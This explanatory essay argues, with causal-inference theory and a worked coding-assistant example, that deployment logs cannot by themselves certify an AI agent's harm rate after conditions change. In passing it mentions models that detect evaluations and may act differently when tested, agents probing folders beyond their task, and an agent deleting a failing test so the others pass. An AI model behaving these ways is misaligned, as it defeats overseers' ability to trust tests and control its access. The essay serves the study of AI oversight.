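# Why monitoring a deployed AI system cannot by itself certify its behavior under changed conditions

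## What a deployment log records and what a safety certificate claims

A deployment log records the inputs, actions and effects of an AI system in use, as far as the log's designers chose to keep them. Companies keep such logs to find faults, bill customers and catch misuse. They also use a long log with few harms to argue that, because the system has behaved well for a year, it can have new users, stronger tools or less supervision. This argument uses evidence from the source deployment, where the company collected the log, to support a claim about the target deployment, which often does not exist yet.

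Logs matter more now that many AI systems are agents, which don't only answer questions but also use tools to act, such as by running code or sending messages. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that developers' tests before release mostly run in controlled environments, and that a model may respond differently to the same input on two occasions. They therefore consider it necessary to measure systems after release, both to check that they work as expected in real use and to detect unforeseen outcomes.

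### What a log holds and what it lacks

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a practical guide, defines a log as any record generated when someone uses an AI system. This includes the user's messages and instructions, the model's replies, its written-out reasoning, its requests to use tools, the tools' output, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a failing test. The log might hold the request, the assistant's reasoning, a command to open a file, the text of the file, the edit, and the time of each step. Many developers add a monitor, a second program that reads the session and scores it for danger. The programmer might complain the next day that the edit wiped out some work. That complaint becomes a reported harm if somebody connects it to the session.

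A deployment log can be very informative. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), which covers test runs rather than live use, reports that signs of unsafe behavior often appear in an agent's reasoning before they appear in its actions. A pass-or-fail score would miss them. Logs of live use also record facts that no test before release could have measured. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with the company's own models, found that the longest stretches of unbroken work by its coding agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. That figure depends on what users ask for and how long they leave the agent alone.

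Some gaps in a deployment log come from what developers choose to store. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of a common standard for software logging, recommends recording how many tokens (word fragments) a model reads and writes, but makes recording the messages themselves optional. Claude Code can send an organization a step-by-step trace of each session. According to Anthropic's documentation, tracing is off by default, and an organization that turns it on still gets no prompt text, tool inputs or tool contents unless it asks for them. Even then, Claude Code stores a tool's output only when the call succeeds. Privacy is a good reason for much of this, but two companies with "complete logs" of the same product may still hold very different evidence.

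*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging methods commonly keep inputs, outputs and running times, while fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), which examined 63 public documents about agents, makes the related criticism that a record of an agent calling an outside service does not show who authorized the call or whether anybody checked the result.

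Some gaps would remain even if developers stored everything they could. Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests from its business customers into one session. It also cannot tell whether financial trades ordered by its model are executed, or whether a person later reviews the agent's work. Rao and colleagues add that monitors often lack information about users' identities and intentions, as well as trustworthy reference answers for checking the output.

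A deployment log can show that something changed without showing why. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies of monitoring, describes a shopping site whose log shows a sudden drop in page visits by younger users. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, a competitor's sale may have drawn younger shoppers away, or a change in the data format may have corrupted the counts. The engineer should wait in the first case, retrain the model in the second and repair the data pipeline in the third, but the drop looks the same in all three. To choose, the engineer has to look outside the model's own log, at the campaign calendar or the pipeline's error records.

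### Watching and intervening

More cars crash on days when a town sends out more salt trucks, because ice leads the town to send trucks and also causes crashes. Ice is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together even where neither causes the other. A causal diagram shows such relationships with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. In this example, arrows go from ice to trucks, from ice to crashes, and from trucks to crashes, because salt prevents some crashes. Leaving out an arrow assumes that there is no direct effect, so a diagram without an arrow from crashes to trucks assumes that the town does not send trucks in response to crashes.

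An intervention sets a variable from outside instead of observing the value it happens to take. For example, a mayor could intervene by keeping the trucks in the garage on a random half of the icy days. There would presumably be more crashes on those days, the opposite of what the ordinary record suggests.

With software, interventions are often cheap. *PRISM* (2026), a method for trimming the tools an agent may use, rejects the habit of calling a tool important because the agent calls it often. It asks whether the agent can still finish the task without it. Leaving aside the choice of which other tools stay available, the measure is

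necessity = P(success | do(tool available)) − P(success | do(tool removed)),

where "do" marks a value that the experimenter has set. The method resets a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before every run, and so measures both terms directly. A tool that an agent calls all day may score near zero if another tool would serve as well. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) uses randomized interventions to estimate what a review of an agent's tool calls does to its work. In one of the test suites the estimated effect varied across agents and capabilities, and at some decisions a review may do harm.

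Assigning a behavior can also defeat the purpose of studying it. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) note that an agent told to be curious shows obedience, not necessarily curiosity. They instead gave 200 agents the same 18 tasks and recorded which agents opened files that the task did not need. Once an agent had done so, its odds of later probing beyond its assigned folder were 1.96 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55), after adjustment for the underlying model, the task and the depth into the task. If the link is causal, preventing the curiosity would prevent about a quarter of the probing. Jiang and Colditz acknowledge that the data alone cannot show whether it is causal. For example, each agent carried a notebook from task to task, and an entry in it might have prompted both behaviors.

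Anthropic had evidence of both sorts when it changed Claude Code's default permissions for most subscribers in August 2026. Before then, users had to approve each action unless they chose otherwise. In auto mode, the new default, an automated classifier reviews the actions instead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) compares real sessions that the company's safety system had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different habits or been doing different work. The sample also excluded sessions that the system had not flagged and accounts that had not agreed to the use of their data.

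The company's experiment replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Differences between the people who choose each mode cannot explain that gap, because the testers and auto mode faced the same commands. But the experiment measured the gap only in a test environment, and people may well guard their own projects more closely.

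### The claim about the target

To certify a system is to support, at a stated confidence, the claim that its harm rate in the target deployment, p_T, is below a stated limit, L. The log gives an estimate of p_S, the harm rate in the source. A longer log makes that estimate more precise but does not make p_S and p_T equal. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) similarly describes auditing as a statistical check, under uncertainty, on whether a system breaks set limits. That check continues while the system runs, but a developer often needs the certificate before the target deployment exists, for instance as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

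Any difference between source and target is a changed condition. For AI systems it is useful to sort these differences into five kinds.

- The mix of users and tasks may shift. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and Anthropic thinks that the larger, more varied population may explain part of a decline in the longest working times.
- Tools and permissions may change. An agent that could only read files gets the right to delete them, or no longer has to wait for a person's approval.
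- The model itself may change, often at the vendor's choosing. Participants in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues named rapid releases from vendors as an obstacle to monitoring.
- Oversight that the system can notice may change. Rao and colleagues cite models that detected an evaluation, which raises the suspicion that such models act differently in tests and in use.
- The world may respond to the system. In the permission experiment, Anthropic found that testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

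One business decision can change several of these at once, so methods for reusing logs tend to assume that this doesn't happen. For example, *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent's existing logs to assess a planned change to it, assuming that nothing else changes and that the agent does not anticipate the change.

Getting from p_S to p_T usually takes two further assumptions, coverage and invariance. Coverage means that every situation that matters in the target also occurs in the source. A restaurant that has never served peanuts cannot learn from its own books how many guests react to them. Statisticians call their version positivity, and *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) explains that nobody can estimate the effect of a treatment from a sample in which the treatment never occurs. Invariance means that a mechanism works the same way in source and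 target. The same cook, using the same pan and recipe, may get a soft egg after four minutes of boiling at sea level but a runny one in a mountain town, where water boils at a lower temperature.

Coverage can partly be checked by counting, at least for situations that somebody thought to record. Invariance is harder to establish because it concerns conditions for which the log has no entries. Support for it has to come from a trial in the target setting, knowledge of how the system works, or a series of earlier changes that made no difference. Causal theorists use selection diagrams, which are causal diagrams that mark the mechanisms that may differ between two settings. When their assumptions are too weak to determine a single harm rate, they give bounds on it instead.

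Logs can still be useful predictors. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, grant that an association due to a confounder can support useful forecasts within a specified setting. If next month's users, tools and model are much like this month's, this month's harm rate is probably the best single guide to next month's. But when two accounts fit everything in the log and disagree about the target, more observations of the same kind cannot decide between them, as Mukundan and colleagues show. The dispute is therefore over what a developer must add to the log before it supports a claim about another setting, and how good the grounds for that addition have to be.

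### A coding assistant with two kinds of access

In this invented example, a company runs a coding assistant and has logged 200,000 sessions. The assistant could only read the user's files in most sessions, but could also change them in the rest.

| Access | Sessions | Harms | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 190,000 | 19 | 0.01% |
| Write | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |

The company gave write access only to experienced users, so the log holds no session in which a newcomer's assistant could change files. Real products show a milder form of this pattern. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. In a causal diagram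 of the invented company, an arrow runs from experience to write access, and very likely another to harm.

The company now has two plans for expanding. Under the first, it keeps its rule about who gets write access but expects write sessions to grow from 5% to 60% of all sessions. Under the second, it drops the rule and gives everyone write access. What harm rate should it expect under each plan?

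## What causal theory allows one to carry from one setting to another

Both of the company's plans raise the share of sessions in which the assistant can change files. If the company keeps its rule, it only needs to know how often harm occurs in the kind of session that already gets write access, whereas dropping the rule requires knowing what would happen if newcomers had the access it has always withheld from them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and these two questions belong to different levels.

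### Seeing, doing and imagining

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) matches the levels to three human activities, which are seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers questions such as how likely a disease is in a person with a certain symptom (P(y | x)). Doing covers questions such as whether a headache will go away if one takes an aspirin (P(y | do(x))). Imagining covers questions about a past that did not happen, such as whether the headache would have gone away without the aspirin. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the example of a shop that wonders what will happen if it doubles a price, which is a question about doing. The shop cannot answer it from past sales alone, because customers would react to the new price.

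All three levels come from the same structural causal model, a list of mechanisms that each set the value of one variable from its direct causes and from background factors outside the model. Seeing means letting the mechanisms run unchanged. Doing means replacing one mechanism with a constant and leaving the others as they were. Imagining means running the original and the altered mechanisms for the same individual and comparing the results.

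Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented hospital where a quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. High blood pressure occurs only among these resistant patients, nearly all of whom have it. Doctors give a drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure. All resistant patients survive if they take the drug, and 70% survive without it. Of the other patients, none survive with the drug and 30% survive without it. In the hospital's records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. Yet if the doctors gave the drug to every patient, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to none, 40% would. The records are accurate, but they show higher survival with the drug because the doctors gave it mostly to patients it helped. At the level of imagining, about 90% of the untreated survivors would have died had they taken the drug.

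The coding company's log resembles those records, since the company gave write access to the people it thought could handle it.

Bareinboim and colleagues also prove the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which states that for almost every structural causal model, complete data from one level leave some questions at higher levels unanswered. Here "almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Between seeing and doing there are no exceptions, because for any model there is another that produces exactly the same observations but in which some intervention has a different effect.

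In one of their examples, half of all patients get a treatment, half recover, and the two look unrelated. In one model, two independent coin flips decide who gets treatment and who recovers, so treating everybody would leave the recovery rate at 50%. In a second model, each patient has two hidden coins. Patients get the treatment if their coins match, and they recover if their first coin shows heads. The treatment would also rescue patients whose coins show tails and then heads, but under this rule they never get it because their coins don't match. Both models produce the same records, however long anyone keeps them, but treating everybody would raise the recovery rate to 75% in the second model. A small change to the rule would make the hidden effect harmful, which is the risk the coding company faces with its newcomers.

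*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that higher levels do determine lower ones, because observing is the special case of intervening on nothing. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem does not make it impossible to draw causal conclusions from observations, and much of their field studies which added assumptions make such conclusions valid. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) considers models that fit the same observed data but give different predictions about interventions, and quantifies how far one has to move from that data to resolve the difference.

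### Marking what may differ

Applying a finding to a new population requires assumptions of its own. In *External Validity* (2014), Pearl and Bareinboim complain that earlier writers had mostly listed threats, meaning ways this can fail, and say they wanted the conditions under which a finding can validly be carried over.

Their tool is the selection diagram. One starts with a causal diagram that holds in both source and target. For each variable whose mechanism or distribution of background factors might differ between the two, one adds a node S with an arrow to that variable. In the coding example, arrows run from experience to access and harm, and from access to harm. S points to experience if the target has a different mix of users, to access if the company changes its rule about access, and to harm if the company replaces the underlying model with a new version.

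A variable with no S pointing to it is assumed to have the same mechanism in both settings, which is invariance in graphical form. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026), a paper on health records from several sites, uses Pearl's hierarchy to classify one such assumption, that the same biological mechanism operates at every site, as a claim about interventions. The hierarchy theorem then implies that observations alone will not in general establish it.

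The analyst wants to know the effect of x on y in the target, written P\*(y | do(x)). The analyst has observations from both the source and the target, but experiments only from the source. Formally, the effect is transportable if every model that fits both the selection diagram and these data gives the same value for it.

A separation test can often determine whether a result carries over. The analyst first deletes all arrows into the treatment X, because the source's experimenters set X themselves. The analyst then looks for a set of measured variables, Z, that blocks every path from S to the outcome Y when Z and X are held fixed. Holding a variable fixed blocks a path if the path's arrows run through the variable in one direction, or if they lead out of it on both sides. If two arrows on the path point into the variable, it blocks the path unless the analyst holds it or one of its effects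 fixed.

If Z passes the test and consists of traits that people have before treatment, the transport formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z).

One takes the effect in each group from the source's experiment and weights it by the group's share in the target. The proof uses the do-calculus, three rules for rewriting expressions that contain "do", which Pearl (2012) reviews in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*. Depending on what the diagram separates, the rules let one drop an irrelevant observation, exchange an action for an observation, or drop an action without effect. For the formula above, one writes the target effect as P(y | do(x), s) and splits it by group:

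Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s) P(z | do(x), s).

Z separates S from Y, so s drops out of the left-hand factor. Treatment cannot change a trait that people already had, so do(x) drops out of the right-hand factor, which leaves P(z | s), or P\*(z). The experiment in the source now gives the left-hand factor, and observations in the target give the right-hand one.

### Three cases and their formulas

Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate the theory with a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose results somebody wants to use in New York. The percentages below are invented.

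In the simplest case, New Yorkers are older, and age affects how people respond to the treatment. S points to age, and age separates S from the outcome, so the formula above applies. Say the treatment cures 80% of younger patients and 40% of older ones. If Los Angeles has equal numbers of each, the cure rate in the trial is 60%. If three quarters of New Yorkers are older, the rate in New York should be 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%.

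Now suppose that nobody recorded age, but both cities recorded language proficiency, which depends on age and has no effect on the treatment or the cure. The two cities differ in proficiency. If this is because New Yorkers learn languages younger, while the age distributions are the same, S points to proficiency and the correct formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x)).

The cure rate in New York is still 60%, and reweighting by proficiency would give the wrong answer. In the diagram, the arrows from S and from age both point into proficiency, so the path from S to the cure is blocked unless the analyst holds proficiency fixed. A New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal proficiency will tend to differ in age, which affects the cure. But if proficiency differs because the cities' ages differ, the trial's result does need adjusting. The recorded data fit both explanations, so choosing the right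 formula requires knowing how the difference arose.

Using the number of past sessions to measure a programmer's skill can be misleading in a similar way. If the target product starts a new session after every short break, its users will have higher counts without being any more skilled.

In the remaining case, the recorded variable is something that the treatment changes, such as a marker in the blood that in turn affects the disease. The cities differ in how strongly the marker responds. S points to the marker, and the formula is

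P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z | x).

The weights are now the shares of each marker level among treated New Yorkers, because the shares for the whole city would include people who never took the drug. Suppose 90% of treated patients with a low marker recover, and 40% of those with a high one. If the drug lowers the marker in 80% of treated Angelenos, 80% of them recover. If it lowers the marker in only half of treated New Yorkers, 65% of them recover. The formula also requires that no hidden common cause links taking the drug to the marker in New York. If there is one, a second experiment is needed there to find out how the marker responds to the drug.

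For a coding assistant, the marker might be whether users check the edits. If write access makes the target's users check less often than the source's users did, a correct forecast requires the rate of checking among target users with write access, which cannot be estimated from the source's log.

### What a verdict of "not transportable" means

Analysts may fail to find a formula because none exists or because they did not look hard enough. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, give an algorithm that distinguishes these cases for causal effects. It takes a selection diagram and returns either a correct formula or a structure in the diagram that proves there is none. They also show that the do-calculus is complete for this task, meaning that its rules, together with ordinary probability, can derive a formula whenever one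 exists.

To prove that an effect is not transportable, one constructs two models that both fit all the available data but give different effects in the target. Bareinboim and Pearl's smallest example has a treatment, an outcome, a hidden common cause of both, and an S pointing to the outcome. In both models, nobody recovers in the source's ordinary records, half recover in its randomized trial, and everybody recovers in the target's ordinary records. If everyone in the target then receives the treatment, all of them recover in one model and only half in the other. So a perfect record in the target, even combined with a proper experiment in the source, does not determine the treatment's effect in the target.

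Such a verdict holds only for the diagram and the kinds of data the analyst supplied, and it does not mean that the target is dangerous. Pearl and Bareinboim note that further assumptions, for instance that an effect runs in only one direction, can make more transfers valid. The analyst can also answer the question directly by running an experiment in the target.

### Answering the coding company

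The theory so far covers carrying the results of experiments from one setting to another. Pearl and Bareinboim show that one can then ignore a difference in who tends to receive the treatment, represented by an S that points only to X, because randomization in the source removes its influence. Deployment logs usually don't come from experiments. The coding company had reasons for giving some sessions write access, and those reasons contributed to the 0.2% harm rate.

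Using a purely observational log to predict the effect of write access under new conditions therefore requires two inferences, and grounds for one do not support the other. The first is from association to effect, or from the harm rate in sessions that had write access to the rate that would follow if the company gave access regardless of its usual reasons. The second is from source to target, or from the company's past users and conditions to its future ones.

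If the company keeps its rule, only the gap between source and target matters, provided that the new write sessions come about in the same way as the old ones. Pearl and Bareinboim mention that their method can also carry statistical findings from one observational study to another, which is what this plan calls for. With write sessions at 60%, the expected harm rate is

0.4 × 0.01% + 0.6 × 0.2% = 0.124%.

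That is more than six times the 0.0195% that the log shows for all sessions together, although no mechanism has changed.

The figure assumes invariance, meaning that sessions of each kind go wrong as often as before. This assumption hardly matters for read-only sessions, since even doubling their rate would raise the total only to 0.128%. It matters much more for write sessions. Many of the new ones may come from experienced users who used to work read-only. Applying the 0.2% rate to them assumes that access among experienced users did not depend on how risky their tasks were. If team leaders had switched on write access only for small repairs, all the write sessions in the log would be small repairs, and rebuilding a payment system might go wrong far more often.

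If the company drops the rule and newcomers account for 70% of sessions, the harm rate is

p_T = 0.3 × P(harm | do(write), experienced) + 0.7 × P(harm | do(write), newcomer).

For experienced users, 0.2% is a fair estimate if access did not depend on how risky their tasks were and if their sessions go wrong as often as before. The log has no entries for newcomers with write access, so coverage fails and their rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The overall rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.3 × 0.2% = 0.06% to 0.06% + 70% = 70.06%.

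### Bounds for situations missing from the log

The economist Charles Manski derived bounds of this type in 1990. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) sets out the version for a treatment and an outcome that are each either yes or no. Let Y₁ be the outcome that a person would have with treatment, and let X = 1 for people who had it. Then

P(Y₁) = P(Y₁ | X = 1) P(X = 1) + P(Y₁ | X = 0) P(X = 0).

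The data supply everything except P(Y₁ | X = 0), the probability that untreated people would have had the outcome if treated. Setting this probability to 0 and then to 1 gives the two ends of the range.

The same formula shows how much the assumption about risky tasks narrowed the range of possible harm rates. Suppose that experienced users ran 20,000 of the logged sessions, half of them with write access, and that the company cannot rule out that access depended on the task. If all their sessions had write access, their harm rate could then be anywhere between 0.1% and 50.1%, and the range for the whole plan would widen to 0.03%–85.03%.

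A longer log would not narrow these ranges. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), Manski separates statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows, from identification problems, which remain in a sample of any size. But an ideal experiment on a known fraction of a population still puts bounds on the whole population, even if nothing justifies extending its result to the rest, as Manski points out in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025). Under the assumptions above, the coding company's 30% of sessions from experienced users provides bounds in the same way.

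Statisticians have often found such bounds too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran tried worst-case bounds for surveys with missing answers in the 1950s and abandoned them as too conservative. A manager may not know what to do with a range from 0.06% to 70.06%, whose upper end assumes that newcomers do damage in every session. Nobody seriously expects that much damage, but the reasons for expecting less come from outside the log, and a wide range makes it obvious that somebody has to supply them. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one narrows the range.

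One such assumption is that similar cases have similar outcomes. In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) use it to evaluate a new decision rule from data collected under an old one. They estimate the part of the new rule's results that the data cover and put bounds on the rest, assuming a limit on how fast the expected outcome can change with distance from the covered cases. In two partly simulated tests, the bounds were valid and narrower than those computed without the assumption.

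The coding company could reason in the same way. Suppose it counts people as experienced from their 50th session, that users who have just reached that point show the 0.2% rate, and that the rate with write access changes by at most 0.01 percentage points per session of experience. Then even a complete beginner's rate cannot exceed 0.7%.

| Assumption about newcomers with write access | Harm rate if everyone gets write access |
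|---|---|
| None | 0.06% to 70.06% |
| Harm at least as often as with experienced users | 0.20% to 70.06% |
| As above, and at most 0.01 points of change per session of experience | 0.20% to 0.55% |
| Harm exactly as often as with experienced users | 0.20% |

A company that applies its logged write rate to everybody is making the assumption in the last row. Even the weaker assumption in the second row is open to doubt. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, experienced users interrupted the agent more often but also let it run without manual approval more often, so it isn't clear which group would suffer more harm. The table's results depend mostly on the limit of 0.01 points, which the company would struggle to defend without a trial that included newcomers.

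Bounds can be more useful where the gaps are smaller or the outcomes less extreme. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) applies them to other ways of matching reviewers to papers, including some that would create pairings that were impossible before. Reviewers rate their own expertise on a fixed scale, so the method fills in the lowest and then the highest possible score for the missing pairings. Agents that take many steps are a harder case. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) uses Manski's bounds for whole sequences of actions, and these hold regardless of hidden confounding. But the method has to use worst-case values wherever the logged actions differ from the sequence in question. Few logged sessions will still match after forty steps, so the range will probably be close to 0 to 100%.

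### Bounds for mechanisms that may have changed

Manski's basic bounds do not use knowledge of which mechanisms stay the same. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) uses that knowledge when no exact transport formula exists. The method considers every set of models that reproduces the source data and in which source and target share each mechanism not marked with an S, and it finds the highest error or harm rate that any of these sets gives for the target. That rate is a tight upper bound, meaning that the same data and assumptions cannot guarantee a lower figure.

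When the variables have finitely many values, the search can be reduced to a manageable problem. For example, if X and Y are yes-or-no variables and Y depends only on X, there are four ways it can do so: Y is always no, always yes, the same as X, or the opposite of X. A model then needs only a probability for each combination of one of these four ways with a value of X. For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues use neural networks to approximate the search.

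One of their examples compares three classifiers, programs that predict a label, in two source settings and one possible target.

| What the classifier uses | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label's direct causes and an unstable signal | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The label's direct causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| An effect of the label with a stable mechanism | 3% | 5% | 4% |

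The unstable signal was almost free of noise in both sources but no better than chance in the target. Anyone who chose by source error alone would probably pick the classifier that fails, whose error could reach about 90% in the worst target the assumptions allow. The third classifier did well without using any cause of the label, so signals other than causes can also be safe to use if the mechanisms behind them stay the same.

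Jalaldoust and colleagues found the same pattern with images of handwritten digits. A digit's color agreed with its label 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other, but could have any relationship to the label in the target. A classifier with standard training had a worst-case error of about 95%. Two training methods designed to cope with changed conditions had worst-case errors of 90% and 65%, both worse than the 50% of random guessing. A classifier given only gray images had a worst-case error of 25%.

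More source data cannot turn such a bound into an exact figure. If only the mix of inputs changes, which machine-learning researchers call covariate shift, and the new mix is known, reweighting gives the exact rate, as with the 0.124%. But the method assumes coverage, meaning that every combination of values has some chance of occurring in each setting. It can therefore help a company that is about to change its model or its users' habits, but it cannot supply the missing sessions of newcomers with write access.

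### When nobody knows the diagram

All of this depends on a causal diagram, and nobody knows the true one for a language model and its users. The model's behavior depends on billions of learned numbers, and users change their habits as they get used to it. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that a selection diagram requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal diagram, because one has to judge two populations and how they differ. A company might therefore prefer to reweight the log by whatever it has recorded, without using a diagram.

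An analyst who carries a result to a new setting without drawing a causal diagram has still assumed one. Reweighting the Los Angeles trial by language proficiency is right under one account of how the cities differ and wrong under another, and the data fit both. The same is true of reweighting a log by session count, or using last year's harm rate unchanged. Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". If the diagram is drawn, a colleague who knows that the target product counts sessions differently can at least point to the wrong arrow.

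The diagram can also be coarse. Comparing the company's two plans requires variables for experience, access, task risk and harm, but no account of the model's inner workings. Where the company is unsure whether a mechanism will stay the same, it can add an S. If every variable has an S, nothing from the source carries over. A diagram for a new model version should have an S on the assistant's behavior, and the 0.124% would then lose its basis, however carefully the company had weighted its users. Running the new version on logged tasks might restore part of that basis. The company might need an S there even for the same version, depending on how well an agent's past choices predict its choices in new situations.

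This reply shows that nobody can do without assumptions, but not that any particular diagram is correct. The data can rule out some diagrams, because a missing arrow often implies that two recorded variables should be unrelated once one holds others fixed, though many wrong diagrams will pass every such check.

Some statisticians prefer multilevel models, which treat each setting as one member of a family and estimate how much the members vary. In *Long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models* (2012), a statistician whom Bareinboim had asked for comment replied that he found it easier to think about such problems this way. If the coding company had logs from thirty business customers, such a model could use the spread of their harm rates to estimate a range for the thirty-first. This is a sensible way to use a varied record, and nobody has to explain why the customers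 differ. But the estimate depends on the new customer differing from the others in roughly the ways they differ from one another. If all thirty withheld write access from newcomers, their logs would give no direct evidence about a customer that granted it. To get that evidence, the company would have to give write access to some newcomers, preferably chosen at random and working on copies of their files.

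## What past behavior reveals about an agent's choices elsewhere

Suppose the coding company keeps the same model and changes only the assistant's surroundings, for instance by giving it a new tool. The numbers the model learned in training stay the same, and they determine what the assistant does in every possible situation, but the log covers only the situations that came up. To predict what the assistant would do in other situations, an observer has to infer from its recorded choices what it is aiming for and what it expects its actions to lead to.

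Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far such inferences can go.

### An agent that acts on an internal model

The analysis describes an agent as if it chose its actions by consulting an internal causal model of its surroundings. This description has to fit only the agent's behavior, not how the software works inside. A belief, in this sense, is any probability that follows from the internal model, such as an 80% chance that a treatment will work.

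The agent picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to its internal model. Utility is a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a patient who recovers, and the observer knows what it is and can see it in the data. The agent is also "grounded" in the source, meaning its beliefs about the results of each decision there are correct. For every decision d, the agent assigns events v their true probability P_d(v), which is the probability of v when somebody sets the decision to d. Bellot and colleagues consider this reasonable for an agent trained there by trial and error.

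Bellot and colleagues assume that the observer knows P_d(v) exactly for every decision, which takes unlimited data from an agent that has tried every option in every kind of situation. A company with an ordinary deployment log has less data than this, so it cannot work out anything from the agent's behavior that the observer could not.

The preference gap between two decisions d and d\* is the expected utility of d in the new situation minus that of d\*, both computed from the agent's internal model. The observer doesn't know that model, so they have to consider every model that fits the agent's past behavior. If d has higher expected utility than d\* in all of them, the agent will not choose d\*. An agent is weakly predictable in the new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision this way, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

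Weak predictability may be enough for safety if it rules out the dangerous decision. However, the method only rules out decisions that the agent expects to score worse than some alternative. It does not protect against a harmful action that scores well, such as deleting a failing test so that all remaining tests pass.

### Two internal models behind one record

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the problem with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart directly. Types 1 and 4 have high blood pressure. The hospital is considering using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which makes everyone's blood pressure high. The table shows which treatments work for each type in the record, and which would work alongside the second drug under two internal models the AI might have.

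| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Works in the record | Works with second drug, model 1 | Works with second drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | B | B | B |
| 2 | Normal | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Normal | A | B | A |
| 4 | High | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| 5 | Normal | Neither | B | A |
| Recovery with A | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Recovery with B | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both internal models match the record exactly, so an agent with either one would prefer B in the source and correctly predict every result there. Once patients take the second drug, the agent with model 1 still prefers B, while the agent with model 2 switches to A. The models make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was high anyway. Their predictions can differ for the other three types because no patient of those types had high blood pressure in the source.

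The Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which covers causal models in general, explains why a longer record would not help. Here the unknown model is the one that guides the agent, so an observer might know exactly how the second drug affects patients and still not know which treatment the agent will prescribe.

### When an observer can rule out a decision

Theorem 1 in the paper gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision when an intervention fixes some variables at values z. If the outcome is either success (Y = 1) or failure (Y = 0), and the agent sees no other inputs, an observer can rule out d\* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

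P_d(z, Y = 1) + P_d\*(z, Y = 0) > 1.

The record constrains the agent's beliefs only for cases in which z occurred anyway. For all other cases, the observer has to allow for an internal model in which d would fail and d\* would succeed. Under that model, the success probabilities are P_d(z, Y = 1) for d and 1 − P_d\*(z, Y = 0) for d\*. Subtracting the second from the first gives the lowest possible preference gap, which is the left side of the condition minus 1.

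In the medical example, z is high blood pressure. Types 1 and 4 recover with B, and type 1 does not recover with A, so the lowest possible gap in favor of B is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. The lowest possible gap in favor of A is 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8. Without any record both figures would be −1, so the record narrows the possibilities, but both figures are still negative and the observer can rule out neither treatment.

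A simple rule follows from the theorem by a short derivation that the paper does not include. Suppose that the agent's decisions do not affect whether z occurs. Let q be the share of logged cases with z, and let s and s\* be the success rates of d and d\* in those cases. The condition becomes qs + q(1 − s\*) > 1, or

s − s\* > (1 − q)/q.

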